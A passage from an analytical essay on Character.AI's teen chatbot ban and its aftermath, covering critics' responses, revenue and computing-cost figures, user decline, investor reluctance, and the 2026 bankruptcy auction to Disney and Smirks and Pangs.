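Bergman, who was suing the company, praised the ban. He told Bloomberg Government that it was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, but added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the age limit to the ratings that the film and video-game industries give their own products. Internet Matters also welcomed the decision, but said in the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the company should have built in safety measures from the start.

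Jain called it a "good first step" that "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently". The features that encourage emotional dependence remained for adults, some of whom, she said, were also susceptible to manipulation. Anand could reply that teenagers are more vulnerable. In an advisory quoted in Kentucky's complaint, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent. That justifies stricter rules for teenagers but doesn't answer Jain's objection, because adults are also exposed to sycophancy, and if the long-term effects of chatbots are unknown, they are unknown for adults too.

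The harshest criticism was that the pivot amounted to "an admission" that the products had been "inherently unsafe for young users from the beginning". YPulse attributes these words only to "safety advocates" and cites Mashable. They do not appear in Mashable's report on the October announcement, so they may come from its later coverage of Stories. The company made no such broad admission. It told teenagers that most of them used the app within its rules, and Anand denied that specific safety concerns prompted the ban.

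Character.AI also promised to set up and fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to develop safety techniques for AI entertainment. Anand told The Verge that Character.AI employees would staff it at first, that he wanted it to become an industry partnership, and that he would name outside partners within weeks or months. It is unclear whether the lab gained partners or produced any research.

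## Could the strategy pay?

Anand expected the ban on teenagers using chatbots to drive more users away. He was willing to lose some teenagers and hoped to win others back with AI games, short videos and stories. The loss looked manageable, because fewer than one user in ten had declared an age under 18. If the new formats succeeded, adults would use them too, and Character.AI would have something to sell besides conversation.

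Conversation is hard to make money from because each reply from a Character is useful to one person, once, and the company pays for the computing every time. A short video takes more computing to generate than a line of dialogue, but the company pays to generate it once and can then show it to 10,000 people with an advertisement beside it. If those 10,000 people each chatted for a minute instead, the company would have to pay for 10,000 separate conversations. This is probably the best economic case for Anand's plan, but it depends on many people watching each clip, since a tool that let everyone make videos nobody else watched would only add to the company's costs.

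### Subscriptions, advertisements and studios

Character.AI's older source of income was c.ai+, a $9.99 monthly subscription. Sacra lists faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with Characters among the subscription's benefits. The company introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025, around the time Anand took over, and in-app purchases in early 2026. Sacra mentions advertisements in the feed from brands such as Yelp and Webtoon.

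Anand also hoped for partnerships with studios. If he was right about the pull of fan culture, studios had a reason to want their characters on the app, and perhaps to pay for it. But users had already put many of those characters there without a licence, which a studio could treat as free promotion or as infringement. Disney treated it as infringement and sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025. Any studio Anand approached could make the same threat, so he was in a weak position to ask for money.

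### More income from fewer users

In August 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the app. Its revenue was running at more than $30 million a year, and its target was $50 million.

The next detailed figures come from a sworn declaration that Colin Adams, Anand's successor as chief executive, filed with the bankruptcy court on 13 October 2026. Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, which suggests that his job was to manage the sale more than the product. He reported that the company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

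| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (August) | About 12 million (declaration) |
| Average time per active user | 75 minutes a day (August) | 120 minutes a day (declaration) |
| Revenue at an annual rate | Over $30 million (August) | About $64 million (August) |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Average monthly spending on computing | $10 million (whole year) | $7 million (January to August) |

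The company's revenue roughly doubled, to $5.3 million a month (about $64 million a year), in a year that included the ban. Most of the increase came from advertising. Landymore (2026), in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*, reports total revenue of $2.8 million in December 2025, which would mean that nearly all of the growth came after teenagers lost chat. But Rijo gives the same figure for subscriptions alone in August 2026, so one of them may have mislabelled it.

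These numbers show little income from the new formats. Subscriptions and advertising add up to the whole $5.3 million, which leaves almost nothing for studio deals or other sources. Stories and videos may have earned some money from ads in the feed or persuaded a few people to subscribe. At the full price, $2.8 million in subscription revenue represents about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of 12 million users. The number of subscribers would be somewhat higher if the company counted its revenue after app-store fees.

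Going by the company's figures, the fall from 20 million users to 12 million is too large for the ban alone to explain. Self-declared minors made up fewer than 2 million of the 20 million, so more than 6 million of the lost users must have come from the rest of the audience. Some of those were doubtless teenagers who had lied about their age, but minors would have had to make up 40% of the audience to account for the entire fall.

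Part of the fall may not be real. Sacra dates the figure of 20 million to early 2024, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million in October 2026. People may have kept repeating the same round number for over two years. Adams may also have defined an active user more strictly. Rijo points out that the declaration does not make clear whether its figures for users and time come from before or after the ban.

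The total time spent on the app may hardly have changed. If both averages cover all monthly users, 20 million people at 75 minutes a day spent 25 million hours on it daily, and 12 million at 120 minutes spent 24 million. Character.AI could have lost 8 million people who used it for seven or eight minutes a day while everyone else's use stayed the same. But companies often average only over the people who open an app on a given day, and in that case the comparison would need daily user counts for both years.

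### Why the company still lost money

In August 2026 Character.AI had an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month. Adding its revenue gives monthly costs of roughly $13.3 million to $14.3 million. Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs, which would be $6.0 million to $6.4 million a month, more than the company's revenue.

Actual spending on computing supports this estimate. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reading of the declaration, gives $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Salaries and benefits came to another $19.7 million, or about $2.5 million a month. Even with no legal bills, marketing or rent, the company would have spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff and lost more than $4 million a month. This supports the company's statement in its filings, reported in Koebler's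 *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Computing had cost much more in 2024, at $13.8 million a month, before the company moved to cheaper processors and switched from developing its own foundation models to further training open-source ones. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* adds that an optimisation in January 2026 halved the cost per token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Sacra also describes a competitor, Chai, that reached about $40 million in annual revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by running smaller models. That is about $4 a user, against about $5.30 at Character.AI. If the user counts are comparable, Character.AI was already earning more per user than Chai, and its larger problem was the cost of serving each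 user.

Anand could claim some credit for improving the company's finances. In 2025 computing cost about $7.5 million a month more than the company was earning in August of that year. By August 2026 the gap between average computing costs and revenue had shrunk to about $1.7 million a month. Another year of similar progress might have covered the computing and a good part of the payroll, but the company had to find funding for that year.

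### Investors and lawsuits

About a year after Character.AI's founders left, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that executives were discussing both a sale and a new investment. The executives hoped to raise a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Even $200 million would have covered losses at the 2026 rate for about two years. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away.

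Computing costs therefore explain most of the loss, while legal exposure helps to explain why nobody would finance it. Other AI companies have lost far more and survived because they could raise new money or, like Google and Meta, draw on an advertising business. An investor in Character.AI would have been paying for computing and, quite possibly, for settlements of unknown size. Banning teenagers from the chatbots could reduce the risk of new harm, but the company was still exposed to claims over old conversations, and Kentucky sued after the ban took effect.

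The company's explanations mix these causes. It told the court that AI entertainment "has proven to be costly to develop and grow", and that potential liabilities and "regulatory engagement" had added to the strain. The publicity around the filing put more weight on outside pressure. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A company facing lawsuits has some reason to blame them, but the computing figures are the same whichever cause it emphasizes. Staff departures made matters worse. Many employees left because, in the company's words, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

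### Complaints from adult users

The measures that reduced the losses also made the app less pleasant for the adults who could still use the chatbots. Landymore describes more advertisements, tighter limits on use and cheaper models that users called "lobotomized". The blog Robo Rhythms argues that Character.AI was deliberately replacing its most enthusiastic role-players with a quieter mainstream audience that would suit regulators and advertisers, and that the old users were leaving faster than new ones arrived.

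That would be a serious failure for a strategy built on role-play, and it fits the fall in users. It fits less well with the rise in average time from 75 minutes to 120, since losing the heaviest users should lower the average. The blog's evidence is one writer's reading of the company's decisions, with no count of who left. According to the figures, advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, despite any irritation the advertisements caused.

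People were also still willing to pay for AI companionship. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on phones and tablets between January and March 2026, more than twelve times what they earned in the same months of 2023. Anand had steered Character.AI away from the companion label while that market was growing quickly. Dropping the label may have had little effect on revenue, since adults could still use the app for companionship.

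The ban probably did little to cause the bankruptcy. Revenue rose after it, and the company saved the computing costs of teenagers who stopped chatting. The ban may still have slowed growth by removing future subscribers and the friends they would have brought. The reported figures contain no evidence that teenagers came back for the new formats in large numbers.

### Disney and the auction

On 18 September 2026 Disney named Anand as its first chief technology officer, about a year after its cease-and-desist letter. He was to start on 2 October and oversee areas including AI platforms, data management and engineering, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026).

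The appointment looks like part of a larger arrangement. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice that refers to a transition services agreement between Disney and the company, also dated 18 September. Such contracts usually commit a seller to keep providing services to a buyer for a time. Rijo reports that Adams told the court Disney had hired the chief executive "up front", before the bankruptcy.

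Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October, ten days after Anand's start date at Disney. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company planned to sell itself under the court's supervision and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid.

Disney made the opening offer of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The offer excluded the app, its users and their chat histories. Anand had hoped that studios would bring their characters to his platform, but Disney instead hired him and bid only for the technology.

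The bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware on 13 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid of $10 million only on condition that the people behind the bidder be named, and Character.AI then identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale over the privacy of users' chats.

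Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash makes up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million, along with some of the company's legal claims. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for the app equals about six months of its revenue at the August rate, or about four months of its losses, so the new owner will have to cut costs or raise income quickly.

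Judge Brendan Shannon must still approve both sales, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app.

Adults are to keep their accounts, Characters and chat histories under the new owner. The company says no under-18s' accounts or associated data will pass to Smirks and Pangs. This protects the teenagers Character.AI has correctly identified as under 18, but it also leaves the buyer without the audience Anand meant to win back. Any teenager who had stayed for Stories would have to start again with a new account, if the new owner admits teenagers.
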